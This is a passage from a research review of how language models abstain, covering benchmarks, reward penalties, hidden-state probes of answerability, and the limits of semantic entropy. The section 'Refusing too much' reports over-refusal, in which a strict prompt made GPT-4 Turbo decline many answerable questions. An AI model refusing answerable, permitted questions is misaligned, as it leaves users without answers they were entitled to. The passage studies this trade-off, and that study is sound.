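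The argument about scoring is theoretical, but some experiments support it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example answers and human preferences, then got worse in the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Ren and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning only on answerable maths problems. The model's F1 score for recognising defective reasoning questions fell from 68.6 to 21.4.

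They then tried rewarding the model for abstaining in the right places. A correct answer scored one point, and so did correctly labelling a problem as defective or too hard. Saying "too hard" about an ordinary problem scored zero, and any other response lost a point. For ordinary problems, this is the same as the one-point penalty, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The training data were maths problems, some of which a language model had rewritten to remove a condition or to make them extremely difficult. The labels came from the rewriting and from the known answers to the original problems.

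With this reward, Qwen3 4B's F1 for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning questions, and its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.4%. On knowledge questions, which it had not trained on, this F1 rose from 7.6 to 20.7. Qwen3 8B improved by similar or larger amounts.

However, a penalty alone doesn't help a model identify which of its answers are wrong. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 10% of the time will keep giving them unless the penalty is very harsh. Penalties need to be combined with training that improves the model's confidence estimates.

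### How well models abstain

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues) tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions to which a model should not give a definite answer. The main measure is recall, the share of those questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions about unknowable facts to nearly zero on one set of medical questions. Making models larger hardly helped; for example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

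Fine-tuning models to reason before answering made abstention worse by 24% on average. This average covers two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with the ordinary chat model it was built from. Abstention also got worse on maths and science questions, where the reasoning models are otherwise stronger. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the reasoning models often made one up.

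Letting s1.1 reason longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not improve abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, so part of the failure is in reporting uncertainty, not detecting it. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall for both kinds of model without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions.

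A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show large differences between models but not small ones.

Reasoning had more mixed effects on UA-Bench, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues. They compared versions of Qwen3 at five sizes with and without extended reasoning. On maths problems, the reasoning version at every size was worse at recognising its own limits. The largest model's F1 fell from 84.8 to 0.0, though its accuracy barely changed. On knowledge questions, the reasoning versions did better at three sizes and worse at two. Perhaps training on solvable maths problems teaches a model that it can solve every maths problem, but teaches it little about whether it remembers a fact.

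Models also described questions as flawed when they lacked the knowledge to answer them. One question, which has a definite answer, was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. Models that didn't know the answer often called the question vague or unverifiable. Models also made the opposite error, attributing a flaw in the question to their own limits. When a word problem omitted a production rate, they introduced a variable for it and then said that the problem was beyond their ability.

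The F1 scores in UA-Bench need to be read alongside accuracy. If a model declines to answer an answerable question, the benchmark counts that question as one the model failed, so declining can never lower the score for recognising its own limits. A model that called every question "beyond my ability" would identify all its failures and be right half the time after the benchmark's adjustment for set size, giving it an F1 of 66.7. On knowledge questions, none of the 18 models scored much above that. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 67.4, but it also recognised defective questions well, with an F1 of 74.2, which a model that always declined would not do. On reasoning questions, GPT-5 mini reached 89.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 86.6, both well above 66.7.

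The reasoning models tested in AbstentionBench date from early 2025, and the newest models in UA-Bench are GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so neither benchmark measures how well the strongest current models abstain. Extrapolating to those models would be risky because the type of training made a large difference in AbstentionBench, while size made little, and companies can change their training from one model to the next.

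### Refusing too much

A model that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so any gain in abstention has to be weighed against the right answers lost. In AbstentionBench, models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered. But most of these were ordinary chat models, and pushing a model to abstain more can make it abstain on more of those questions too.

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. For half the questions, the only correct option was "I Don't Know/None of the above". When a prompt strongly warned the model against wrong answers, it chose that option on 62.2% of these questions, up from 32.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 48.0% to 38.4%.

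The other reported figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo declined about 31% of the answerable questions under the strict prompt, compared with 8% before. For every 100 answerable questions, the prompt added 23 refusals, which replaced about 13 wrong answers and 10 right ones. That is a poor result, though some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses among four options.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA are much better in this respect. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more than o4-mini did, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, but it does show that a model can abstain often and still give almost as many right answers as one that abstains far less.

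The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Ren and colleagues found that giving models the option to abstain lowered their accuracy on knowledge questions but hardly changed it on reasoning questions. When wrong answers aren't penalized, a model that partly remembers a fact often does better to guess, but it is less likely to guess if the prompt permits abstention.

### Knowledge or style

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" might be responding to its own lack of knowledge, or to the kind of wording that went with that answer in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the training questions labelled "unsure" were usually less predictable as text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exam questions, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, averaged 116 for the "unsure" questions and 22 for the others. A model could therefore learn much of the labelling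 from how unusual a question's wording is.

They also gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, which had no part in the labelling. Its answers usually varied more on the questions the LLaMA models had failed. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's average entropy was 0.74 for those the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had failed and 0.44 for those it had answered correctly. The labels therefore reflect, to a considerable degree, which questions are hard for language models in general.

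R-Tuning's most impressive result has the same ambiguity. The trained models refused 87% to 99% of the questions in three collections that contained only unanswerable questions, some with false premises and others about invented concepts. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%. But a model that refused anything unfamiliar would have done just as well as the R-Tuning models, so the test should also have included answerable questions written in the same style.

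Ren and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. They trained models only on maths, yet the models also got better at recognising their limits on factual questions, which look nothing like maths problems. The training may have improved a general ability to judge what the model can do. It may also have made the models more likely to say "beyond my ability" about anything difficult, which by itself would raise their F1.

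A stronger test would keep the question the same and change the information given to the model, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK) when they supplied a Wikipedia article. If saying "I don't know" depends on whether the model has the answer, a model that abstains on the rodeo question should answer it when given the article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, and should still abstain when given an equally long article on rodeos that doesn't contain the answer.

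## Questions that have no answer

Reading-comprehension tests resemble the experiment of swapping one article for another, because each question comes with a passage and some passages don't contain the answer. Researchers have used these tests to find out whether a model's hidden states indicate that the answer is missing, even when the model invents one.

### Signs of a missing answer in hidden states

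In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three models, all now old, with 11 to 30 billion parameters. They used questions from three collections. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. Natural Questions consists of Google searches. To make a search unanswerable, they paired it with the paragraph of the retrieved article closest to it in meaning, other than the one marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue has questions that need facts from several paragraphs, at least one of which is missing for the unanswerable questions.

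For each model and collection, they trained an answerability probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. They compared it with the replies themselves, counting any attempt at an answer as a judgement that the question was answerable. One prompt simply asked for an answer, and another added a hint that the question might be unanswerable and what to reply in that case. These are the F1 scores for recognising unanswerable questions, as ranges over the three models:

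| Questions | Replies, no hint | Replies, with hint | Probe, no hint | Calling every question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

The last column can be calculated from the number of questions of each kind. It shows that the results for Natural Questions are less impressive than they look, because 69% of its test questions are unanswerable. On the other two collections, the probes did much better than a rule that rejects every question.

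Without the hint, the models answered most of the questions that the probes could identify as unanswerable. The hint closed most of this gap between the models and the probes on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, while barely changing the probes' scores. The models may therefore have been following an instruction to answer rather than overestimating what the passage contained. The hint also lowered scores on answerable questions by 7% to 8% on average.

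Slobodkin and colleagues also examined replies that the models generated but did not output. Beam search generates text by keeping several candidate replies and outputting the most probable one. When the search kept more candidates, the candidates more often included one that identified the question as unanswerable, though the top candidate hardly changed.

The researchers removed the information that the probes find, to test whether the models use it. They used a projection that changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Applying it as the 20-billion-parameter model began its replies to SQuAD questions lowered F1 from 50.1 to 31.2. The model's exact-match score on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the projection did some general damage. Removing an unrelated direction would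 show how much. Even so, this is better evidence than a probe alone, because it suggests that the model's replies depended on the removed information.

### Reasoning models and unsolvable maths problems

Telling a model that a question may have no answer does not always make it abstain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models maths problems that lacked a solution. One asked for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. The prompt asked the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information. On SUM, a collection of competition problems that its creators made unsolvable by deleting or altering something, the models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

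In some of the other replies, the model made up a detail to fill the gap, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it kept returning to the missing information until it reached its 10,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it replied "I don't know" at least once. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. I give the explanations less weight because the request reveals that the problem is flawed. Making the same request about solvable problems would show how readily the models invent a flaw.

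Liu and colleagues also trained probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, using hidden states from throughout the reasoning. To classify a new problem, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, ending above 80% for most models.

The unsolvable problems are altered versions of ordinary ones and share their topics and most of their wording, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a style of question. But a probe that reads the end of the reasoning may be detecting what the model has already written, such as a remark that an operation is undefined. A program that searched the text for such remarks could also do well. The probes' accuracy early in the reasoning is therefore more informative about the hidden states than their accuracy at the end.

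Whatever the probes detect, it is useful. Liu and colleagues built a method that monitors hidden states during reasoning and intervenes to encourage abstention when the problem seems unsolvable. These are its results on SUM:

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | With the intervention | Accuracy on solvable problems | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
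| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5. Most abstentions also came with a correct reason. Qwen3 14B gave a correct reason on 69% of unsolvable problems, up from 48%. A general tendency to say "I don't know" would have lowered accuracy more and produced fewer correct reasons.

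### When the wording gives the answer away

It is easy to overstate the gap between what a model's hidden states represent and what its replies show. A forum post from 2026 describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware, which has 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question told the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%. Llama abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. The post concludes that the model has a clear representation of whether a question has an answer but often doesn't use it when replying.

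The answerable questions in the SelfAware dataset come from existing collections such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The unanswerable ones come from elsewhere and include questions about opinions, hypothetical situations and the future. For example, an answerable question might ask which river flows through Vienna, and an unanswerable one whether people will ever live forever. A probe could separate the two groups by topic or phrasing without detecting whether a question can be answered.

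*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested how well a question's words alone predict whether it has an answer. It trained a classifier on TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to rare words. The classifier scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect, on both SelfAware and KUQ, another collection of questions whose answers nobody knows. When trained on one collection and tested on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91.

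If word counts transfer almost as well as probes, good transfer from SelfAware to KUQ doesn't show that a probe detects anything more abstract than vocabulary. This weakens a common defence of probes, that they work on collections they were not trained on. Slobodkin and colleagues found that their probes transferred between reading-comprehension collections, but compared them only with probes on the model's first layer. Those first-layer probes used a single token's vector before the model had combined it with the rest of the text, so they couldn't show how much the words of the question and passage reveal about whether the question can be answered.

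Probes separated the two kinds of questions with scores of 0.98 to 0.99 even on questions that the word-count classifier got wrong, so word counts can't fully explain the probes' performance. The probes could still be using features of phrasing that word counts miss, such as word order.

It is less clear whether models represent questions that nobody can answer separately from other defective questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested six models and found that probes transferred better between SelfAware and KUQ than from either to unsolvable maths problems. But it corrected for wording only in the transfer between SelfAware and KUQ. When the transfers to maths problems were corrected in the same way, the difference held in only four models, in one of them by just 0.02. The paper calls the matter unresolved.

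The forum post has a separate problem with its labels for Llama's replies. By its own counts, Llama abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Llama may not have known some of the answers, because HotpotQA questions can be hard without their supporting articles. But many of the labels could also be wrong. A 3-billion-parameter model assigned them, and the post reports a check of only 15, all of which were correct. A model that mislabels 10% of replies would still have a 21% chance of getting 15 in a row right. The labelling model might, for example, mistake a long explanation of why nobody knows the answer for an attempt to give one.

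The post also reports that a probe on Llama's hidden states scored the unanswerable questions it answered as more clearly unanswerable than the ones it declined. This finding may not mean much if the labels are unreliable. It could also arise if the probe responds to a playful or speculative style that also makes a model more willing to reply, and the post suggests something similar.

A few controls would settle most of this. The experimenter should report how well a classifier does when it sees only the words, and should use pairs of questions that differ only in the detail that makes one unanswerable, such as "How many eyes does a spider have?" and "How many eyes does the sun have?" The answerable questions should include many that the model gets wrong, because otherwise the probe may be detecting questions the model can't answer rather than questions that have no answer. People should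 label a few hundred replies of each kind by hand. The experimenter should also change the hidden states along the direction the probe uses, and check that this changes how often the model abstains on unanswerable questions but has little effect on answerable ones.

### Ten samples for a question with a false premise

Semantic entropy needs no examples of unanswerable questions, so it can't learn their style. But its value depends on how the model responds to the question. Here are some possible sets of ten samples for "How many eyes does the sun have?"

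| Ten sampled replies | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| "Two" every time | 0 |
| Ten different numbers | 2.30 |
| "The sun has no eyes" every time | 0 |
| Five times "The sun has no eyes" and five times "Two" | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy gives a clear and warranted warning only for the set of ten different numbers. It gives the lowest possible score to both the first set, which consistently gives an invented answer, and the third, which consistently corrects the question. The mixed set scores below the rodeo question's 1.03, even though half of its replies state outright that the question is faulty.

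Low entropy can therefore mean that the model either accepts or rejects the false premise. Farquhar and colleagues treat replies such as "unknown" as maximally uncertain. Their rule would not apply to "The sun has no eyes", and if it did, it would assign the highest uncertainty to the best possible reply.

Refusals can also produce high entropy. "The sun is a star" and "I can't answer that" are both sensible responses to the question, but neither entails the other, so the software would put them in separate groups. Ten objections with differently stated reasons could score 2.30, the same as ten different invented numbers.

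A better procedure would first separate replies that object to the question from replies that answer it. The share of objections is a useful signal, and semantic entropy could then measure disagreement among the answers. This procedure still wouldn't detect the problem when a model gives the same answer, such as "Two", every time.

Experiments confirm that abstentions can make an entropy score misleading. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with the entropy of the answer's first token, a cruder measure than semantic entropy. When the comparison included abstentions, entropy's AUROC was close to or below chance for a LLaMA and a Gemma model, and the probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.37 higher than entropy's across all three models tested. Entropy probably did poorly because a model about to refuse often gives its first token a high probability.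 Entropy was better than the probe at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71.

### Several good answers

Semantic entropy can also mislead when a question has several correct answers. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the example "What is a date?" Suppose a model answers that it is a fruit in five of ten samples, a day in the calendar in three and a romantic meeting in two. The entropy is 1.03 nats, the same as for the rodeo question, but here every answer is acceptable. If the model gave the same nonsensical definition in all ten samples, the entropy would be 0.

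Their alternative is to have a classifier or another language model judge whether each sampled answer is adequate, and to use the share of adequate answers as the confidence score. In the example, the score is 1 for the three sensible definitions and 0 for the nonsensical one. This score closely resembles the training target for P(IK), but it relies on a judge instead of reference answers. On older models with up to 30 billion parameters, it predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

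The method could in principle also handle the question about the sun's eyes, since a judge should accept an answer that corrects the premise and reject one that gives a number. But if the judge shares the model's misconceptions, it will approve them, and the method will miss the same errors as semantic entropy.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of multiple answers using 539 sets of three questions on closely matched topics. In each set, one question has a single answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is too ambiguous to answer without more information. For example, a question that names three European football tournaments and asks which club was first to win them all has one answer, Juventus. If the question refers only to "all three of those tournaments", the reader can't be sure which tournaments it means.

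They scored detectors with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as the system rejects the most uncertain answers. It is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for rejecting in the best possible order. These are the ratios for semantic entropy and for confidence that the model stated as a number after answering:

| Method | Model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
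|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Semantic entropy | Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.432 |
| Semantic entropy | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.391 |
| Stated confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence | Gemma 3 12B | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.460 |
| Stated confidence | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.556 |

Questions with several valid answers clearly hurt semantic entropy for Gemma but not for Llama or Qwen. The problem Ilia and Aziz describe is real, but it may be smaller in practice than the date example suggests. When a question asks for any member of a list, a model might name the most famous one each time. Some lists are also short. One question asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, so even a model that alternated between them would have an entropy of only 0.69.

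### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguous questions lowered the ratio for semantic entropy in all three models. Llama responded with a clarifying question to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, Qwen to 0.7% and Gemma to none. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as an error, even if it fit the intended meaning.

These rates are low partly because the prompt asked only for a short answer in one sentence, which leaves little room for a question back to the user. The result still matters for detection, because a model that settles on one reading of a question may give the same answer every time. Sampling then measures how sure the model is of its answer under that reading, not whether the reading is right.

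Stated confidence did better than semantic entropy here for two of the three models. On the ambiguous mixture, it had the highest ratio of the 20 methods tested for Qwen and the second highest for Gemma. It did worse than semantic entropy for Llama, the smallest model. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that the method works better with larger models, but with only three models, each from a different company, the effect of size can't be separated from other differences.

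*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) examines how well uncertainty predicts errors when an answer counts as right if it fits any reasonable reading of the question. For example, "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to dyslexia or to an anagram. Error rates rose with semantic entropy on clearly unambiguous questions, but on highly ambiguous ones they were similar whether entropy was low or high.

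They therefore trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and combined them according to how ambiguous a question seemed. For Qwen3 14B, with semantic entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the prediction rejection ratios were:

| Questions | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels from the dataset | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
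| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

Oddly, predicted ambiguity scores help more than the labels the predictor was trained on. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded score is more useful than a yes-or-no label. I suspect the predicted score also carries other information about likely errors. With another uncertainty measure on TriviaQA, the labels changed the ratio only from 0.204 to 0.196, but the predicted score raised it to 0.568. Ambiguity alone can hardly explain that jump, so the gains with the labels, 0.050 and 0.032 in the table, are a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity contributes.

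The Pac-Man example suggests the same thing. Someone who asks how many levels the game has could accept 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated the chance of an error at 73.8%, and the one that used predicted ambiguity estimated it at 0.0%. Yet the ambiguity score for this question was only 0.53, compared with 0.44 for a question about how many lines a sonnet has. That small gap seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two estimates.

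### Tests on the same questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also measured how well different signals detect ambiguity itself, in one of the few comparisons of semantic entropy and hidden states on the same defective questions. They used AmbigQA, where people had labelled which questions were ambiguous. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while classifiers trained on hidden states at the end of the answer reached 0.71 and 0.73, depending on the layer.

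On TriviaQA, the hidden-state classifiers no longer had an advantage, scoring 0.54 and 0.56 compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. A language model produced the ambiguity labels for that dataset, so they may be less accurate. The AmbigQA result also needs the control for wording, because the classifiers, unlike semantic entropy, learned from labelled examples in the same collection.

A second comparison comes from systems that search for passages and give them to the model along with the question. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025), three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions with five retrieved passages each. One collection, RefuNQ, contains questions about things that don't exist, so no retrieved passage can supply a real answer. These are the AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers on RefuNQ:

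| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| P(True), with solved examples and sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Trained predictor of passage usefulness | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The trained predictor is a small separate language model that reads the question and one passage at a time and predicts how useful the passage is. It learned from cases where the main model had answered using a single passage. The training target was higher when the answer was right and when the passage supported it. The system uses the highest predicted usefulness among the five passages as its confidence.

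Semantic entropy did much better on PopQA, a collection of ordinary factual questions, where its AUROCs for the same three models were 0.73, 0.79 and 0.74. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata suspect that the models answer confidently about things that don't exist and then fail to recognise the mistake.

Their scoring may also contribute to the low figures. It counts a refusal as an error, on the grounds that refusing signals uncertainty. If a model refuses ten times in the same way, semantic entropy is 0 and the method loses points for failing to flag an error, even though the model was right to refuse.

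The test also doesn't show how well a probe would perform, because the winning predictor doesn't use the main model's hidden states. It detects when a passage is unlikely to help, which depends as much on the question and the passage as on the model. Unlike semantic entropy, it also had training data from the task.

Few studies seem to compare semantic entropy directly with an answerability probe on SelfAware, SQuAD 2.0 or KUQ. Results on answerable questions can't replace such comparisons, because a probe trained to predict correctness learns something different from one trained to predict answerability. Semantic entropy may also behave differently when the samples have no right answer to agree on.

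Even on answerable questions, the choice of method can matter a great deal. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) applied six methods of finding knowledge gaps to multiple-choice questions. In the worst case, two methods agreed about whether the same model knew the answer on only 7% of the questions. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods reject very different shares of the questions, so it is weak evidence about which method is right.

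### Which method suits which question

The case for a trained detector is fairly strong when context is missing. Probes recognised missing information in both passages and maths problems, and Liu and colleagues improved abstention by acting on the hidden states. For questions about a supplied passage, a developer should first try telling the model that the answer may be missing. In tests by Slobodkin and colleagues, this raised the models' F1 from below 50 to more than 80 on two of the three collections, without any training.

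There is less evidence on how well these methods handle questions with false premises. A trained predictor clearly beat semantic entropy on one kind, questions about things that don't exist, but it depends on retrieved passages. Without those passages, sampling is useful mainly for finding out whether the model sometimes rejects the premise. If even two replies in ten reject it, the system has a specific claim to check, which an entropy value doesn't provide.

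Neither approach detects ambiguity well. Even the best hidden-state result, 0.73, misses many ambiguous questions, and semantic entropy was barely above chance on the same collection. Asking the model for its confidence may work better with larger models. A system could also ask the model to list possible readings of the question before answering, which would reveal the ambiguity even if the model's answers always followed the same reading.

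Questions about an unknown future are the hardest to assess because the collections that include them, such as SelfAware, mix them with other kinds and have the wording problem. A fairer test would use pairs such as "Name the winner of the 2014 World Cup" and "Name the winner of the 2054 World Cup", which differ only in the year. Repeated sampling could easily fail on the second question, since the answers of a model that always says "Brazil" have an entropy of 0. Sampling may also be unnecessary, because in AbstentionBench some models already abstained on nearly every question in a small set about unknowable facts.

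## Whether a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's

If a correctness probe on Llama's hidden states gives the rodeo question a high risk score, the probe may have detected that Llama lacks the fact, or only that the question is obscure. In the second case, anyone could make the same prediction from the question alone.

In one test, researchers train two predictors of whether model A will answer a question correctly, one on A's hidden states and the other on model B's. Both models have processed the question, so both sets of hidden states contain information about its topic, length and obscurity. If A's states still predict A's errors better, they contain "privileged knowledge", information about A's correctness that an outside observer can't get from the question.

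### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2022, on two models with 12 billion parameters and identical architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, on trivia questions.

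The two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the informative questions are those that only one of them got right. There were 650 that only model A got right and 826 that only model B got right. These are the average P(IK) scores:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

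Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. A shared rating of difficulty can't easily explain this, because two models estimating how hard a question is for anyone should give lower scores to the same group. The effect is small, though, and each model's average score was below 0.5 even on the questions that it alone got right.

The scores are therefore partly specific to the model, but that doesn't require privileged knowledge. Each model's training data recorded which questions it had answered correctly. If A is weak on sport and B is weak on opera, each could learn its own weakness from its record, but any other model trained on that record could learn it too.

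Kadavath and colleagues addressed this by swapping the records. They trained both models on A's record and both on B's, which gave four predictors with these AUROCs:

| Model used as the predictor | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted B's, by 0.026. The two models predicted A's success equally well. Results were similar on the questions where the two models differed.

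This lopsided result could arise if B is simply the better predictor. To separate that from an advantage in predicting oneself, let S(X→Y) be the AUROC when model X predicts model Y's success. The average self-advantage is

[S(A→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B) − S(B→A)] / 2

This cancels out any general difference between the predictors, and any difference in how predictable the two models are. The result is 0.013, and B's general advantage as a predictor, calculated in a similar way, is also 0.013. The two effects would add up when B predicts itself and cancel when the target is A, which matches the table. With only one pair of models, a difference this small could easily be due to chance variation in training.

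### How agreement between models hides the difference

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They left the models unchanged and trained probes to predict correctness from the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. For each target model, they compared a self-probe, which uses the target's own hidden states, with peer probes, which use the other models' hidden states. They also tried an embedding model, which turns text into vectors that represent its meaning. They trained every probe on the same labels, which recorded whether the target's greedy answer was right.

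The questions came from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka, and HotpotQA without its supporting articles) and two maths datasets (MATH and GSM1K). On the full test sets, self-probes had no clear advantage. On factual questions, they did slightly better than the embedding model, but for two of the three target models they only matched the best peer probe. On maths problems, the peer probes and the embedding model did as well as the self-probes.

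Gemma was the exception, since a probe on its own hidden states predicted its errors on factual questions better than probes on other models' hidden states did. But among peer models, Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best predictors of Llama's and Qwen's errors. They may just represent questions better, which would help predict any model's errors.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the test was hiding real differences, because the models agreed too often. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that out of 100 questions, A and B both get 60 right and both get 20 wrong, and each gets 10 right that the other gets wrong. Now suppose a probe on B's hidden states detects perfectly whether B knows the answer, and detects nothing else. It gives a low risk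 score to 60 of A's 70 right answers and to 10 of A's 30 wrong ones, so as a predictor of A's errors it has an AUROC of

(1 + 60/70 − 10/30) / 2 ≈ 0.76

That is a fairly good score for a probe with no direct information about A. A self-probe would have to score higher to show any advantage, even if A's hidden states contained a lot of information about A that B's lacked.

### Testing only where the models disagree

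Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes again on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which in the example are the last 20. The probe that detects B's knowledge ranks every pair in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0, because A is right exactly when B is wrong. A rating of general difficulty would score about 0.5. A probe can score higher if it has learned which topics A is good at, but a peer probe can learn that from A's labels too, so the relevant measure is still how far the self-probe beats the peer probe.

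They used the disagreements only for testing and trained the probes on all kinds of question. If they had trained on disagreements alone, a peer probe could have learned to detect whether B knows the answer and predict the opposite for A, which would have worked very well without using any information about A.

On factual questions, the self-probes now beat the best peer probe in all nine combinations of model and collection, and each difference was statistically significant. On maths problems there was still no advantage. In a further comparison, Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3 32B, both as a target and as a stronger peer. These are the differences in AUROC between the self-probe and the best peer probe, averaged over layers:

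| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

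The advantage on Mintaka was less consistent. It was 0.032 for Llama but zero for Qwen3 32B.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the self-probe's gain in AUROC over the peer probe, divided by the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect 1, so it does not mean a gain of five AUROC points. For example, an improvement from 0.500 to 0.534 is 6.8% of that gap.

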